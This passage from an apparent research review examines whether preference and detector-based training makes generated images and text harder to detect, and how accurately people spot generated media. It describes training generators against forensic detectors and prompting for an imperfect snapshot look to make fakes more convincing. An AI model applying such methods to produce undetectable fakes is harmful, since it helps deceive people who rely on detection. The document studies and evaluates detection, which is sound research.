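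The stage of denoising that the training acts on also matters. Shen and colleagues trained only on the last quarter of the noise levels, where texture and colour take their final form. Annotators then marked many more pictures as too smooth, too saturated or lacking detail than when the training acted on the first quarter.

FLUX.1 Krea, which Black Forest Labs released to address oversaturated textures, relies more on human selection. *RealGen* describes Krea's method as large-scale manual collection of high-quality pictures followed by preference training, and criticizes its cost and dependence on annotators' personal taste. FLUX.1-dev with SRPO did better than Krea in Shen and colleagues' comparison, but the two were close in the RealGen team's tests.

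### Photographs as the standard

Raters who choose between two generated pictures can say only which is better, and both may look fake. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* gives examples from a widely used dataset of these choices where the preferred picture has obvious defects or unnatural colours. According to the paper, training on such pairs often makes pictures smoother without making them more realistic overall.

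Its alternative uses professional photographs as the preferred images in training pairs. An older generator repaints the most eye-catching part of each of 512 photographs, and the repainted version becomes the rejected image. Training first raises the probability of real photographs relative to the generator's own pictures, and then applies DPO to the pairs. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this raised all six automatic scores. A measure of technical image quality rose from 4.09 to 4.26, whereas DPO on 851,000 human-labelled pairs lowered it to 3.96. In a study with 18 participants, people preferred the retrained model's pictures to those of the baselines.

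A control experiment weakens the case that the photographs were responsible. The team repeated the procedure on the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, replacing the photographs with popular AI-generated pictures from the website Civitai. All six scores were higher than with photographs. The scores therefore measure something other than closeness to photographs. A forensic test might have measured that closeness, but the experiment didn't include one.

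Mao and colleagues use reference pictures to keep retraining the reward model, because a generator can learn to exploit the weaknesses of a fixed one. In their method, Adv-GRPO, the reward model learns to tell reference pictures from the generator's latest output, while the generator learns to score well on the reward model. Evaluators preferred the quality of Adv-GRPO's pictures to that of pictures from ordinary PickScore training in 70% of comparisons, although the PickScores were almost the same, 22.78 against 22.82.

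This looks like the ideal detector reward described earlier, but Mao and colleagues used references generated by Qwen-Image, another image generator, instead of photographs, with eight per prompt. Adversarial training selects for realism only if the references are real. Here, Qwen-Image's distribution replaces p_real in the formula for the ideal reward, so even perfect training would teach the generator to copy Qwen-Image, including any traces that the reward could detect. The team also moved the generator towards anime and science-fiction styles by changing the references.

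Li and colleagues trained PortraitGen with a reward learned from portraits of known origin, and they included photographs in the training groups. In ordinary GRPO, the generator makes every picture in a group, so the groups contain no photographs. Each of their groups contained eleven generated portraits and one real one. They worked out the sequence of noisy codes from which the generator could reconstruct the photograph, so that an update could make those denoising steps more probable.

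Li and colleagues found that content scores improved substantially only when training used both photographs and the new rewards. They scored portraits from 0 to 2, with a 0 for AI artifacts. The original model, FLUX.1-dev, averaged 0.63. It fell to 0.51 with the new rewards but no photographs, and to 0.61 with photographs but standard rewards. The full method scored 0.97. DanceGRPO and Pref-GRPO, two methods that train on general preference, scored 0.65 and 0.61, close to the original model's score.

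The model that gave the content scores also supplied part of the training reward, so the 0.97 is not an independent result. The fall to 0.51 is striking because training lowered a score it was supposed to raise. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to groups of very similar portraits, which got nearly uniform scores and left the generator little to learn from. The only human evidence is a small study in which five undergraduates compared 100 pairs of portraits and preferred PortraitGen's to those of FLUX.1-dev and DanceGRPO for realism. They compared generated portraits with one another, so the study does not show whether they could tell any of them from photographs. Li and colleagues did not run a held-out forensic detector.

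### Training against detectors

*RealGen* starts from the premise that a more realistic picture should be harder for a detector to identify as AI-generated, so its reward comes mostly from two detectors. Forensic-Chat, a vision-language model, detects visible flaws such as greasy skin, malformed hands and unnatural background blur. OmniAID responds to finer signs such as frequency artifacts and abnormal noise. A third component of the reward checks that the picture still matches the prompt. The RealGen team first fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on examples, mainly photographs, and then trained it with GRPO for about 230 steps. They also used the same reward to train a language model that expands short prompts before they reach the generator.

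A reward from detectors needs to be paired with a second reward or penalty of this kind. *SPARED* (2026), which pits an image editor against a detector, identifies two ways for an editor to earn a reward given only for fooling the detector: leaving the original photograph almost untouched, or producing something that no longer resembles a plausible photograph. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) adds a penalty for visually implausible pictures for the same reason. Both methods are meant to find a detector's weak points so that it can be improved. *UniGenDet* (2026) trains the generator to make its internal features more like those the detector extracts from real pictures, instead of using the detector's score as a reward.

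RealGen introduces RealBench to measure its results. RealBench is a collection of 1,000 captioned photographs in seven categories, weighted toward portraits. Generators make pictures from the captions, and those pictures go through two kinds of test.

In the first test, detectors estimate the probability that each picture is real. They include the two detectors from the reward and two held-out ones. The held-out detectors are Effort, a specialist forensic detector, and GPT-5, a general OpenAI model told to look for artifacts. In the second test, called the arena, GPT-5 compares two pictures for the same caption and picks the more realistic one. Some pairs contain a generated picture and a photograph. If a generator wins half of those contests, GPT-5 rates its pictures as realistic as photographs, on average.

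The comparison closest to the experiment proposed earlier trains FLUX.1-dev on three different rewards. All figures are percentages.

| Reward | Probability real, Effort | Probability real, GPT-5 | Wins against photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 14.85 | 43.03 | 12.61 |
| PickScore | 12.75 | 45.15 | 22.96 |
| HPSv2.1 | 11.46 | 39.00 | 19.12 |
| detectors | 31.71 | 92.79 | 43.41 |

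With the two general preference rewards, GPT-5 chose the generated picture over the photograph more often than before, while Effort's estimate fell slightly, as the weak version of the claim predicts. With the detector reward, both measures rose, as the strong version predicts. The theory also predicts this result for a reward that can respond to hidden traces.

The arena win rates for the preference rewards are hard to reconcile with Shen and colleagues' human ratings, in which HPS training usually reduced realism. GPT-5 and people may disagree about realism, or the difference may come from fine-tuning on photographs. The team fine-tuned its generator on photographs before applying the detector reward, but does not say whether it did the same before training with PickScore and HPS. If it did, the photographs may explain those generators' better win rates. If not, they may account for part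 of the detector reward's apparent lead.

Expanding the prompts to include more scene detail and natural imperfections raised the results further. RealGen then won 50.15% of its contests with photographs, and Effort's estimate rose from 31.71% to 38.35%. Because only the prompts had changed, Effort's estimate must depend partly on what a picture shows, so a rise in it doesn't measure hidden traces alone. Although the pictures did better against photographs, their scores for how much people would like them fell, from 23.58 to 21.75 on PickScore and from 31.87 to 28.24 on HPSv2.1.

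### Two kinds of realism in one table

RealBench also covers 13 generators that the team did not train, and GPT-5 and Effort can rate their realism differently. GPT-Image-1, from OpenAI, won a third of its contests with photographs in GPT-5's judgment but had the lowest Effort score of all.

| Generator | Probability real, Effort (%) | Wins against photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 5.70 | 33.71 |
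| Seedream 3.0 | 8.91 | 36.40 |
| Nano Banana | 11.74 | 42.17 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 14.85 | 12.61 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 18.42 | 37.60 |
| FLUX Pro | 20.94 | 18.20 |
| SRPO | 24.73 | 40.70 |

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings of the generators agree. It is 1 if they match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. RealGen does not report one, but its published scores for the 13 generators give a correlation of 0.23 between Effort's estimates and wins against photographs. A generator's success with GPT-5 is therefore a weak predictor of how it will fare with Effort.

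That figure depends heavily on which generators are in the sample. The same calculation gives 0.87 for the nine open models alone, four of which belong to the FLUX.1 family. Including the four closed models, three of which appear at the top of the table, lowers it. Visible and hidden realism may well improve together within a family, while different families leave different traces, but 13 generators are too few to establish this.

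The choice of detector matters just as much. OmniAID, which also analyses fine-grained features, has a correlation of 0.70 with wins against photographs but only 0.09 with Effort. The two forensic detectors therefore rank the same 13 generators in almost unrelated orders, and the gap between GPT-5 and Effort may come as much from Effort's peculiarities as from a general difference between visible flaws and hidden traces. GPT-5's estimates correlate at 0.92 with the arena results, but this should not count as separate confirmation because GPT-5 is both detector and judge.

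SRPO's result is a problem for the simplest form of the weak version. SRPO starts from FLUX.1-dev and takes its reward from HPS, without using a forensic detector. Yet it raised Effort's estimate by ten points, to 24.73%, while ordinary HPS training lowered it. A reward learned from human votes can therefore raise a held-out detector's estimate if it singles out the realistic look. Either visible flaws and hidden traces are correlated in FLUX.1-dev, as in one row of the earlier worked example, or Effort was reacting partly to gloss that people can also see. In both cases, what the reward favored mattered more than the fact that it was learned from people.

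### How far the RealGen result goes

GPT-5 judged every arena contest in place of people, so none of the win rates above comes from the team's human evaluations, which are in a supplement. The judge also chose which picture looked more realistic, which is a different task from identifying the generated one. A judge could choose the generated picture half the time because it cannot tell the two apart, or because it reliably can but finds some photographs dull.

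The tables have no error bars. If each win rate were based on 1,000 comparisons, its standard error would be at most about 1.6 points, so chance could hardly explain a rise from 13% to 43%. The gap of two or three points between Effort's estimates for the original model and for the preference-trained ones is less certain, and might have disappeared in a second training run. All of these runs used the same base generator, so other models might respond differently.

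Effort's average estimate of 31.71% is also hard to convert into a detection rate. Effort could have scored every picture near 32%, or scored about a third of them near 100% and the rest near 0%. The team does not report how Effort scored the 1,000 photographs, so nobody can calculate an AUROC or a false-positive rate. A useful detector should give photographs a much higher average than 32%. RealGen's pictures may have become much harder to separate from photographs, or may still have been easy to separate at a lower threshold.

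The RealGen team takes the improvement on Effort and GPT-5 as evidence that the generator learned general realism instead of overfitting to the two detectors in its reward. Effort was not used in the training, but it is not fully independent. Zhiyuan Yan, a member of the team, also worked on Effort and Forensic-Chat, and detectors from overlapping teams may share data or methods. A further test, on photographic prompts from another collection, used only the two detectors that had supplied the reward.

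There is little outside evidence on RealGen. Li and colleagues retrained its method on FLUX.1-dev for their own comparison and found a modest gain, with the content score rising from 0.63 to 0.73 and the clarity score falling from 0.96 to 0.87. They judged that the method reduced oily skin but did little for malformed bodies, and their sample portraits from it often resembled oil paintings or anime. They were presenting a rival method and used their own reward models for scoring, so their results are weak evidence either for or against RealGen. The comparison supports some improvement in visible realism but did not test the forensic result.

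The most important missing test is whether a detector retrained on RealGen's new pictures could identify them as fake. RealGen evaluated the pictures only with a version of Effort that had not been trained on them, so the higher estimates do not show whether the detector reward removed the traces or only changed their form.

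## Experiments on text, speech and video generators

The most direct before-and-after tests use text, because several developers release a language model both before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. The earlier version, called a base model, has learned only to continue text. Developers then usually train it to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and then apply preference tuning much like that used for image generators. Existing detectors usually recognize a model's text more easily after these stages than before. But a detector whose training data includes a base model's text catches that text almost as reliably as text from the later version.

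### One model at three stages

Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, compared three versions of Meta's Llama-7B on question answering and instruction following. The versions were the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on preferences. For question answering, they trained the model on posts from Stack Exchange, where users vote on answers to technical questions and many answers mix prose and code. For instruction following, they used models already trained by another project, AlpacaFarm, to carry out everyday requests.

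They ran two detectors on 100 machine-written and 100 human-written texts at each stage. GPTZero is a commercial detector trained on labelled examples. Fast-DetectGPT is "zero-shot", meaning it needs no labelled examples. It uses a language model to measure how much more probable the words in a text are than the likely alternatives. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

| Task and detector | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning |
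|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Fast-DetectGPT | 68 | 80 | 91 |
| Instructions, GPTZero | 59 | 70 | 81 |
| Questions, Fast-DetectGPT | 91 | 89 | 84 |
| Questions, GPTZero | 71 | 82 | 72 |

On instructions, both detectors improved at both stages. With samples of this size, each figure has a standard error of roughly 2 to 4 points, so the total gains of 22 and 23 points are very unlikely to be due to chance. The answers also got better. A judge based on GPT-4 preferred them to a stronger reference model's answers 1% of the time for the base model, 9% after supervised fine-tuning and 21% after preference tuning.

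Xu and Zubiaga conclude that human-feedback training tends to make text easier to detect, but in their question-answering results, preference tuning lowered both detectors' scores, by 5 and 10 points. The answers also became slightly less similar to the reference answers, so they did not clearly improve. Xu and Zubiaga suggest that GPTZero performs poorly on code, which could explain a low score at every stage but not a drop from one stage to the next.

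They attribute the rise on instructions to longer and more repetitive answers. When asked what soil suits a cactus, the base model replied in six words, while the preference-tuned model wrote four sentences, adding advice on acidity, compost, watering and sunlight. Both detectors, especially GPTZero, did better on longer answers. The share of distinct word sequences fell from 42% to 24% and then to 18%, but any longer text repeats common phrases more, so the drop may partly reflect length. The answers did not become steadily more alike in meaning.

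Another weakness of the instruction test is that it compared human experts' answers to biomedical questions with models' answers to everyday requests, so the detectors may have picked up differences in subject matter. This probably affects the level of the scores more than the trend, because the kind of human text stayed the same throughout. A more serious weakness is that the preference labels came from language models imitating human raters, and an OpenAI model wrote the examples for supervised fine-tuning. A model trained to imitate machine-written answers will probably sound more like a machine, whatever human raters prefer.

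### The same openings at matched length

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) controlled for length in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. They had base models and their tuned counterparts continue human-written openings from news articles, college essays, fiction, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts, and kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human author's continuation.

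Pangram, the most accurate of the seven detectors tested, flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' continuations as AI-generated, but only 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. Fast-DetectGPT was the only detector that did not flag tuned text more often, and it wrongly flagged more human writing.

Base models got the opening as plain text, whereas tuned models got an instruction to write a piece that began with it. When Anand and colleagues gave three pairs of models the same plain-text prompt, the detection rate was still 31, 51 and 90 points higher for the tuned models. Prompt format therefore explains part of the gap, perhaps a large part for some models.

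Anand and colleagues found the same drift with a measure that involves no detector. They searched a huge collection of text written before 2023 for the longest match beginning at each word of a continuation. In news articles, the matches averaged 11.7 words for the human authors, 7.8 for the base models and 5.3 for the tuned ones. The order was the same in all five kinds of writing. The base models' matches may be longer than the tuned models' partly because the base models had memorized some passages.

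These results don't isolate the effect of approval, because the tuned models had also been through supervised fine-tuning and sometimes other training. Anand and colleagues concluded from an indirect analysis of two model families that supervised fine-tuning leaves the most consistent signature, while the effect of later stages depends more on the kind of writing. In Xu and Zubiaga's instruction test, each stage accounted for about half of the rise. Preference tuning is probably only one source of assistants' recognizable style.

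### Detectors that have seen base-model text

If a detector flags only 9% of base-model text, the text may have no traces, or it may have traces that the detector never learned to recognize. The second explanation is quite likely for commercial detectors, because their makers have good reason to concentrate on the assistants that people use.

Basani and Chen (2025), in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, ran a test that helps to separate these possibilities. Their detector, DivEye, measures the surprisal of each word, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives the word based on the words before it. A word with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 0.7, and a word with a probability of 1% has 4.6. DivEye calculates these values with GPT-2 and reduces them to nine statistics, including their average, their spread and how abruptly they change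 from word to word. A classifier trained on labelled examples then uses the statistics to decide whether a text is AI-generated. DivEye is based on the idea that people mix predictable and surprising words more irregularly than language models do.

Basani and Chen used eight variants of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers release versions from different stages of training. They collected 600 texts and trained a single detector on three quarters of the material from all eight variants, together with human writing. On the remaining quarter, the detector was right 97.33% of the time for the base model, its lowest score, and every time for the variants trained with DPO or to reason at length.

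97.33% is consistent with 146 correct verdicts out of 150, so the gap between the base model and a perfect score may be only four texts. If the two variants were equally detectable, a split this uneven would still occur about one time in eight. The difference is in the same direction as in most of the other tests, but the result is too close to 100% to show how much tuning matters.

The base model's high score is more informative, because it shows that base-model text evidently has traces that a detector trained on examples of it can find. The score is only roughly comparable with Pangram's 9.2%, since the texts and most of the models differ. Still, the most likely explanation for both results is that assistant training makes text recognizable to detectors already in use, and that a detector trained on base-model text would recognize that text nearly as well.

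### Why approval can leave a mark on style

Basani and Chen propose that training after the base stage confines a model to a "highly structured subspace" of possible texts and so dampens the natural variation in its output. The formula for penalized reward training shows how this could happen. Suppose an answer could begin in ten equally common ways, and raters slightly prefer one, by one point of reward. With β = 0.5, training raises that opening's share from 10% to 45%. Raters who judge each answer separately would miss the repetition, but a detector can learn it from thousands of answers.

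Basani and Chen did not test this explanation directly, and some of their other results complicate it. Raising a model's sampling temperature makes it choose improbable words more often, which should widen its range. Yet DivEye caught 96% of texts from Llama-3.1-8B at the highest temperature they tried and 94% at the lowest. It also flagged almost every string of random words. DivEye therefore seems to respond to departures from human rhythm in either direction, not only to a narrow range. It still identified 91% of texts from Llama-3.1-8B and 92% of those from GPT-4o when the models were instructed to avoid clichés and use rare vocabulary.

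Better evidence that tuning changes different models in similar ways comes from Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*. Rearranging the same formula gives

log(p_new(x)/p_gen(x)) = r(x)/β − log Z

The left side compares a text's probability under the tuned model with its probability under the base model. It recovers the reward that the tuning in effect optimized for, apart from a scale factor and a constant. Liu, Huang and colleagues use this ratio as a detector, so it flags texts that tuning made much more probable.

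With a pair of small Llama models, the method reached an AUROC of 97% on text from four assistants, three of them made by companies other than Meta. The tuned model's probabilities alone gave 80%. A change learned from one company's models can therefore help identify text from another's. But the result depends on the pair, as two small Gemma models from Google reached only 87%. The four assistants, which include GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Instant, are also several generations old.

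Approval scores alone do not reliably separate machine text from human writing. *ReMoDetect* (2024) describes a reward model that did score text from tuned models above human writing, and takes this as a sign that tuning moves text away from what people write. But when Liu and colleagues used three existing reward models as detectors on the same four assistants, the AUROCs were 70%, 51% and 46%, and the last two are no better than guessing. Tuning evidently also changes features of the text that these models don't score, which may include habits copied from example answers and side effects that no rater asked for.

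### Training a model to write like people

Fine-tuning a language model to write like a human can also make its text harder to detect. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), GPTZero performed well on social-media posts from language models before they were fine-tuned, especially when the prompt contained no human-written post. After fine-tuning, its accuracy fell to chance. Other ready-made detectors did slightly better, but none exceeded 61%. These detectors had not been trained on text from the fine-tuned models, so the result does not show that fine-tuning removed the traces of machine generation.

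Research cited by Xu and Zubiaga has shown that a text model trained directly against a detector can defeat it. Ordinary approval training instead rewards the thorough, orderly and polished answers that raters prefer, and people seldom write that way in essays or forum posts.

### From text to speech, video and images

The text experiments are a poor guide to speech and video, which have more places for a hidden trace. Many speech generators end with a vocoder, a component that turns an intermediate description of the sound into a waveform, and many video generators use a decoder much as image generators do. If preference tuning doesn't change these components, it may correct a flat intonation or a hand that passes through a cup while the vocoder or decoder still leaves its statistical traces.

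Developers also ask raters different questions about speech than about text. Scoring how natural a voice sounds is close to a realism reward, whereas picking the better of two answers expresses a general preference. Tuning on naturalness ratings might therefore make voices harder for listeners to identify as synthetic, even though tuning on preferred answers gives text a recognizable style. This prediction is based on how the systems work, and the text results cannot confirm it. Comparing the most and least natural-sounding generators would not settle the question either, because they differ in much besides tuning.

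The text results support one limited conclusion about images, which is that training on approval can push output away from human work and so help a detector that responds to style. In pictures, the closest equivalent to this shift is the gloss and oversaturation that general preference rewards often add. Text detectors respond to patterns of word choice, which tuning changes directly. But a text file contains only words and has no decoder trace, so these experiments cannot show whether an image decoder's marks survive tuning.

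## How well people tell generated media from real

Generated pictures have become much harder for people to spot. US adults identify images from early versions of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. These figures come from Das's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*.

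Both the strong and the weak version of the claim predict a fall like this, since both imply that approval training removes the flaws people see. But almost any account of progress in image generation predicts it too, because over the same years developers also built larger models and trained them on better data, neither of which requires raters. A trend over time can't separate these causes. Comparing hand-picked pictures with unselected ones from the same generator is more informative, because only the selection differs.

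### A wide spread behind the average

Other tests give very different figures. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues report in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* that more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgments in an online quiz run by Microsoft and were right 62% of the time. According to TechSpot, the quiz showed 15 pictures drawn at random from stock photo libraries and various generators, so it probably mixed easy fakes with hard ones.

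Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, deliberately made the task hard by running the captions of real photographs through Midjourney v7 several times each and keeping the most realistic results. The 165 participants, recruited mainly through personal networks and social media, were right 54% of the time. They correctly identified 52% of the generated pictures and 56% of the photographs.

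Hand-picking the images does not always lower people's accuracy to that level. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, also chose their most convincing pictures, but the people who saw them in 2024 correctly identified 76% of the fakes and 74% of the photographs. *Seeing is not always believing* (2023) had reported that people caught only 56% of generated images. Accuracy was higher in the later study, so it does not simply fall as generators improve, and the choice of pictures evidently matters as much as the year.

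Comparing versions of the same generator is a little fairer. Kamali and colleagues' participants caught 76% of hand-picked portraits from Midjourney v5 and v6, while Pavão's caught 52% of hand-picked pictures of men and women from v7. The two tests used different photographs and participants, and Pavão may have picked the pictures more strictly, but the 24-point gap fits Epoch AI's trend. It doesn't show what Midjourney changed between versions.

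Current generators also differ greatly. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as pictures of dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. A language model described each photograph, and six generators each made one picture from the description. Nobody selected among the results. Each of 136 people without forensic training then judged ten photographs and ten generated pictures. They wrongly called 35.8% of the photographs synthetic.

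| Generator | Generated pictures caught (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 48.5 | 56 |
| FLUX.2 Max | 51.0 | 58 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 62.4 | 63 |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1 | 74 |
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0 | 79 |

The last column averages each generator's detection rate with the 64.2% of real photographs that people correctly judged to be real. People called the other 36% synthetic, and someone who called 36% of all pictures synthetic without looking would catch 36% of the fakes. Tan and colleagues instead compare detection rates with 50%, and so describe the results for the two hardest generators as indistinguishable from chance. People caught 48.5% of the Gemini 3 Pro pictures, 13 points more than guessing would, and with roughly 200 judgments per generator the gap is too large to put down to luck. They were poor at this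 task, but they weren't guessing. By the same reasoning, a detection rate of 54% amounts to guessing only if the same people also call about 54% of real photographs generated.

All six generators came from the leaderboard of the voting website Arena, yet people identified one generator's pictures as fake 93% of the time. A generator can evidently do well enough with voters to make the leaderboard without producing realistic pictures, at least of cracked phone screens. Preference tuning is also so common that most of the six have probably had it, and if so, its presence alone cannot explain the 44-point spread among them.

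Mistaking real photographs for fakes deserves as much attention as missing fakes. In Tan and colleagues' test, people rejected 51% of genuine receipts and missed 29% of synthetic ones. They were too trusting of pictures of damaged electronics, rejecting 31% of the genuine ones and missing 43% of the fakes. Half the pictures in the test were fake. If only one in a hundred were fake and people judged in the same way, about 98% of the pictures they called fake would be real. People who expected few fakes would presumably call fewer pictures fake and miss more of the fakes.

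### Choosing the convincing pictures by hand

Kamali and colleagues came closest to directly testing the effect of selecting images for realism by eye. They gathered 749,828 judgments of 1,083 images from 50,444 visitors to a public website. The main phase used 149 real photographs and 450 pictures made with Midjourney, Adobe's Firefly and Stable Diffusion. The team had generated more than 3,000 pictures and kept those that did not look fake at first glance.

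In a second phase, the researchers measured the effect of this selection. They took 39 of the hand-picked pictures, ranging from hard to easy to identify as generated, and ran each prompt again at least 11 times. They put all 482 new pictures on the website without selecting among them. Only 37% of people had identified one hand-picked Stable Diffusion picture as generated. For 12 new pictures from the same prompt, that figure ranged from 42% to 83%, with a median of 59%.

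The hand-picked pictures were harder to identify as generated than 84% of the unselected ones. They fooled more people than the average new picture from the same prompt in 35 of 39 cases, and more than the best new picture in 18. Choosing by eye therefore worked nearly as well as knowing which of a dozen or more attempts would fool the most people.

The size of the advantage depends on how convincing the chosen picture was:

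| Viewers who identified the hand-picked picture | Advantage over unselected pictures |
|---|---|
| 30–50% | 31 points |
| 50–60% | 23 points |
| 60–70% | 11 points |
| 70–80% | 8 points |
| over 80% | 4 points |

The averages for each generator are a better guide to the usual effect of selection than the 31 points. They are 19 points for Firefly, 17 for Stable Diffusion and 8 for Midjourney. The 31 points come from the first row, which contains only the team's greatest successes, and those will look impressive beside an average attempt.

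Kamali and colleagues noticed that Midjourney's pictures often had stylistic faults, such as a cinematic look, and struggled to get rid of them. This may explain Midjourney's small gain, because choosing among a generator's pictures can't remove a fault that nearly all of them share. According to the theory, reward training has the same limit.

Selection by hand fits the theory better than real training does, because the person choosing sees only the visible features and the generator stays the same. Hidden traces should therefore become rarer only if they tend to occur with visible flaws. Kamali and colleagues measured people's accuracy, not software's, so their result supports the first half of the weak version and leaves the second half open.

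Kamali and colleagues also concluded that the need for human selection limits how many convincing fakes anyone can produce. That was a reasonable conclusion about the 2024 generators. But Tan and colleagues' participants caught only about half of the unselected pictures from the three hardest generators, compared with three quarters of Kamali and colleagues' hand-picked ones. The comparison is rough because the subjects differ, and a picture of a torn shirt, for example, can't be identified as fake by a wrong number of fingers. Still, it suggests that some generators now need much less human selection to produce convincing fakes. Preference tuning could have this effect, because it trains a generator to make the kind of pictures people would choose, but so could better base models.

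### What people notice, and how quickly

After the first five pictures, Kamali and colleagues' website set a random limit on viewing time for each one. People identified 72% of generated pictures after one second, 77% after five, 80% after ten and 82% after twenty. Their accuracy on real photographs stopped improving at five seconds. The detection rate for one generated picture rose from 27% after one second to 70% after twenty.

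Tan and colleagues found that slower judgments were less accurate. Participants were right 72% of the time on their fastest judgments (median 12 seconds) and 61% on their slowest (median two minutes). But they chose how long to look, and people spend longer on pictures they find hard to judge. Kamali and colleagues assigned viewing times at random, so their study is better evidence that looking longer helps.

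The extra time helped most with objects that could not work or were oddly made, such as a backpack strap that merges into a jacket. Accuracy on pictures with such flaws rose by 18 points between one second and unlimited time, compared with 11 points for malformed bodies and for waxy or cinematic looks. People also seem to pay too little attention to objects. When the team annotated the 218 harder pictures, they found impossible or malformed objects in 59% and malformed anatomy in 51%. Yet 61% of participants' comments mentioned anatomy and only 21% mentioned objects. The two sets of figures are only roughly comparable, because the comments also covered easier pictures and a language model sorted them.

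Approval training penalizes a flaw only if raters notice it. A rater comparing two portraits will probably mark down a sixth finger but may never look at the strap, and raters who vote quickly can miss flaws that an attentive person could find. Preference tuning should therefore probably correct hands and skin sooner than buckles and guitar strings. Kamali and colleagues did not test this, and the answer would depend on how long raters look and what they are told to look for.

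The subject of the picture had a smaller effect than the paper's summary implies. Kamali and colleagues write that accuracy increases with the complexity of the scene, but the averages for generated pictures do not rise steadily:

- 72.7% for portraits
- 77.2% for single full figures
- 76.2% for posed groups
- 73.4% for candid groups

The difference is clearer among the most deceptive pictures. The hardest tenth of the collection included 16% of the portraits, compared with 3% of the posed groups. A portrait has a simple pose and usually a blurred background, which leaves fewer places for errors. Roca and colleagues found that people did best on portraits and worst on landscapes. The two findings are compatible because Kamali and colleagues' collection was built around pictures of people. Viewers may be much more familiar with faces than with landscapes and still find a single face harder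 to judge than a group.

### The look of an ordinary photograph

Gloss is one of the cues people use to spot generated images, so making a picture less polished can make it look more real. Kamali and colleagues did this by hand. With Stable Diffusion, they used small trained components to add wrinkles and other realistic imperfections, producing what they call iPhone-style images. For a Midjourney portrait of Barack Obama, they first tried prompts with words like "hyperrealistic" and ended up asking for a grainy official portrait shot on Kodak film.

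Tan and colleagues used the same look throughout their test. They left out photographs with studio lighting or strongly blurred backgrounds, preferred real ones with poor framing or motion blur, and prompted the generators to reproduce such imperfections. This may partly explain why the best generators did so well and why people rejected so many genuine pictures, since a smudged edge is weak evidence of a fake when the real photographs are also blurred and badly lit.

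Raters who choose the more attractive of two pictures will often choose the better-lit one, so training on their votes should make generated pictures look more like studio photographs than phone snapshots. A realism reward based on ordinary photographs should have the opposite effect. A person can also ask for the snapshot look in the prompt, with no further training, if the generator can still produce it. Heavy tuning for attractiveness might make this look harder to produce, and the oversaturated pictures in the training experiments suggest that it sometimes does.

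### What a win rate against photographs measures

In many evaluations, judges pick the more realistic of two pictures rather than the fake one. When one of the two is a photograph, the result is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the generated picture is judged more realistic. RealGen reports such a rate with GPT-5 as the judge. A win rate of 50% or more does not necessarily mean that people can't tell the generated pictures from photographs.

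If viewers pick the generated picture as the real one more than half the time, that is evidence that generated pictures differ from photographs, not that the two match perfectly. Suppose a generator makes only neat, symmetrical faces, while half of all real faces are neat and half are irregular. Viewers think neat faces look more real, and they guess when both faces are neat. They will pick the generated face every time the real one is irregular and half the time when it is neat, or in 75% of pairs overall. But a viewer who had learned to suspect neat faces could reverse those choices and identify the fake in 75% of the same pairs.

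Kamali and colleagues cite research in which people judged generated white faces to be human more often than they did photographs of white people. Kamali and colleagues define photorealism by how often people fail to identify a picture as generated. They don't ask whether it looks photorealistic, because the answers would be subjective and would not show whether people can tell real pictures from fake ones. Their measure can also mislead, because accuracy far below 50% would mean that people could see a difference but were misreading it.

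Win rates between two generated pictures, like those in the PortraitGen study, do not show whether either picture could pass for a photograph.

The choice of judge also matters. Tan and colleagues showed their pictures to both people and four vision-language models. The models never labeled a photograph synthetic, but on average they detected only 6% of the Gemini 3 Pro pictures, compared with 48.5% for people. GPT-5.1, a successor to the model that judged RealGen's contests, detected 1.5%. The models' errors were also largely uncorrelated with people's. Satisfying such a judge therefore doesn't show that a generator can convince people, although a model that rarely labels anything fake might still rank pictures sensibly.

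### Voices and video

In the listening and viewing tests that Kamali and colleagues review, which run up to 2024, people found generated voices harder to detect than deepfake videos. In 2020 listeners still rated synthetic voices below human ones for quality and clarity, but later participants could not tell 20-second recordings of generated voices from authentic ones. People still did much better than chance at detecting deepfake videos, possibly because they are so practised at following how a face moves.

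A listener who hears only twenty seconds of audio has little chance to notice repeated intonation or a missing breath, and the video results are older than the current generators. Neither finding separates the effect of training on human ratings from the effect of better models.

### Training people to spot fakes

People seem to get only a little better at spotting generated pictures through experience alone. *Human vs. AI* (2024) notes that earlier tests found no statistically significant benefit from experience with such pictures. Tan and colleagues' participants did no better on their last five pictures than on their first five, and Pavão's participants improved only slightly over repeated sessions.

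Deliberate training worked much better in an Australian National University study described in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (Yildirim, 2026). The researchers first asked 45 people to identify the generated faces in a series, then gave them six blocks of 96 tasks. In each task, participants learned whether a face was real or generated and rated it on broad qualities such as symmetry and attractiveness. On a final test, their average accuracy had "nearly doubled", and the best participants were almost perfect.

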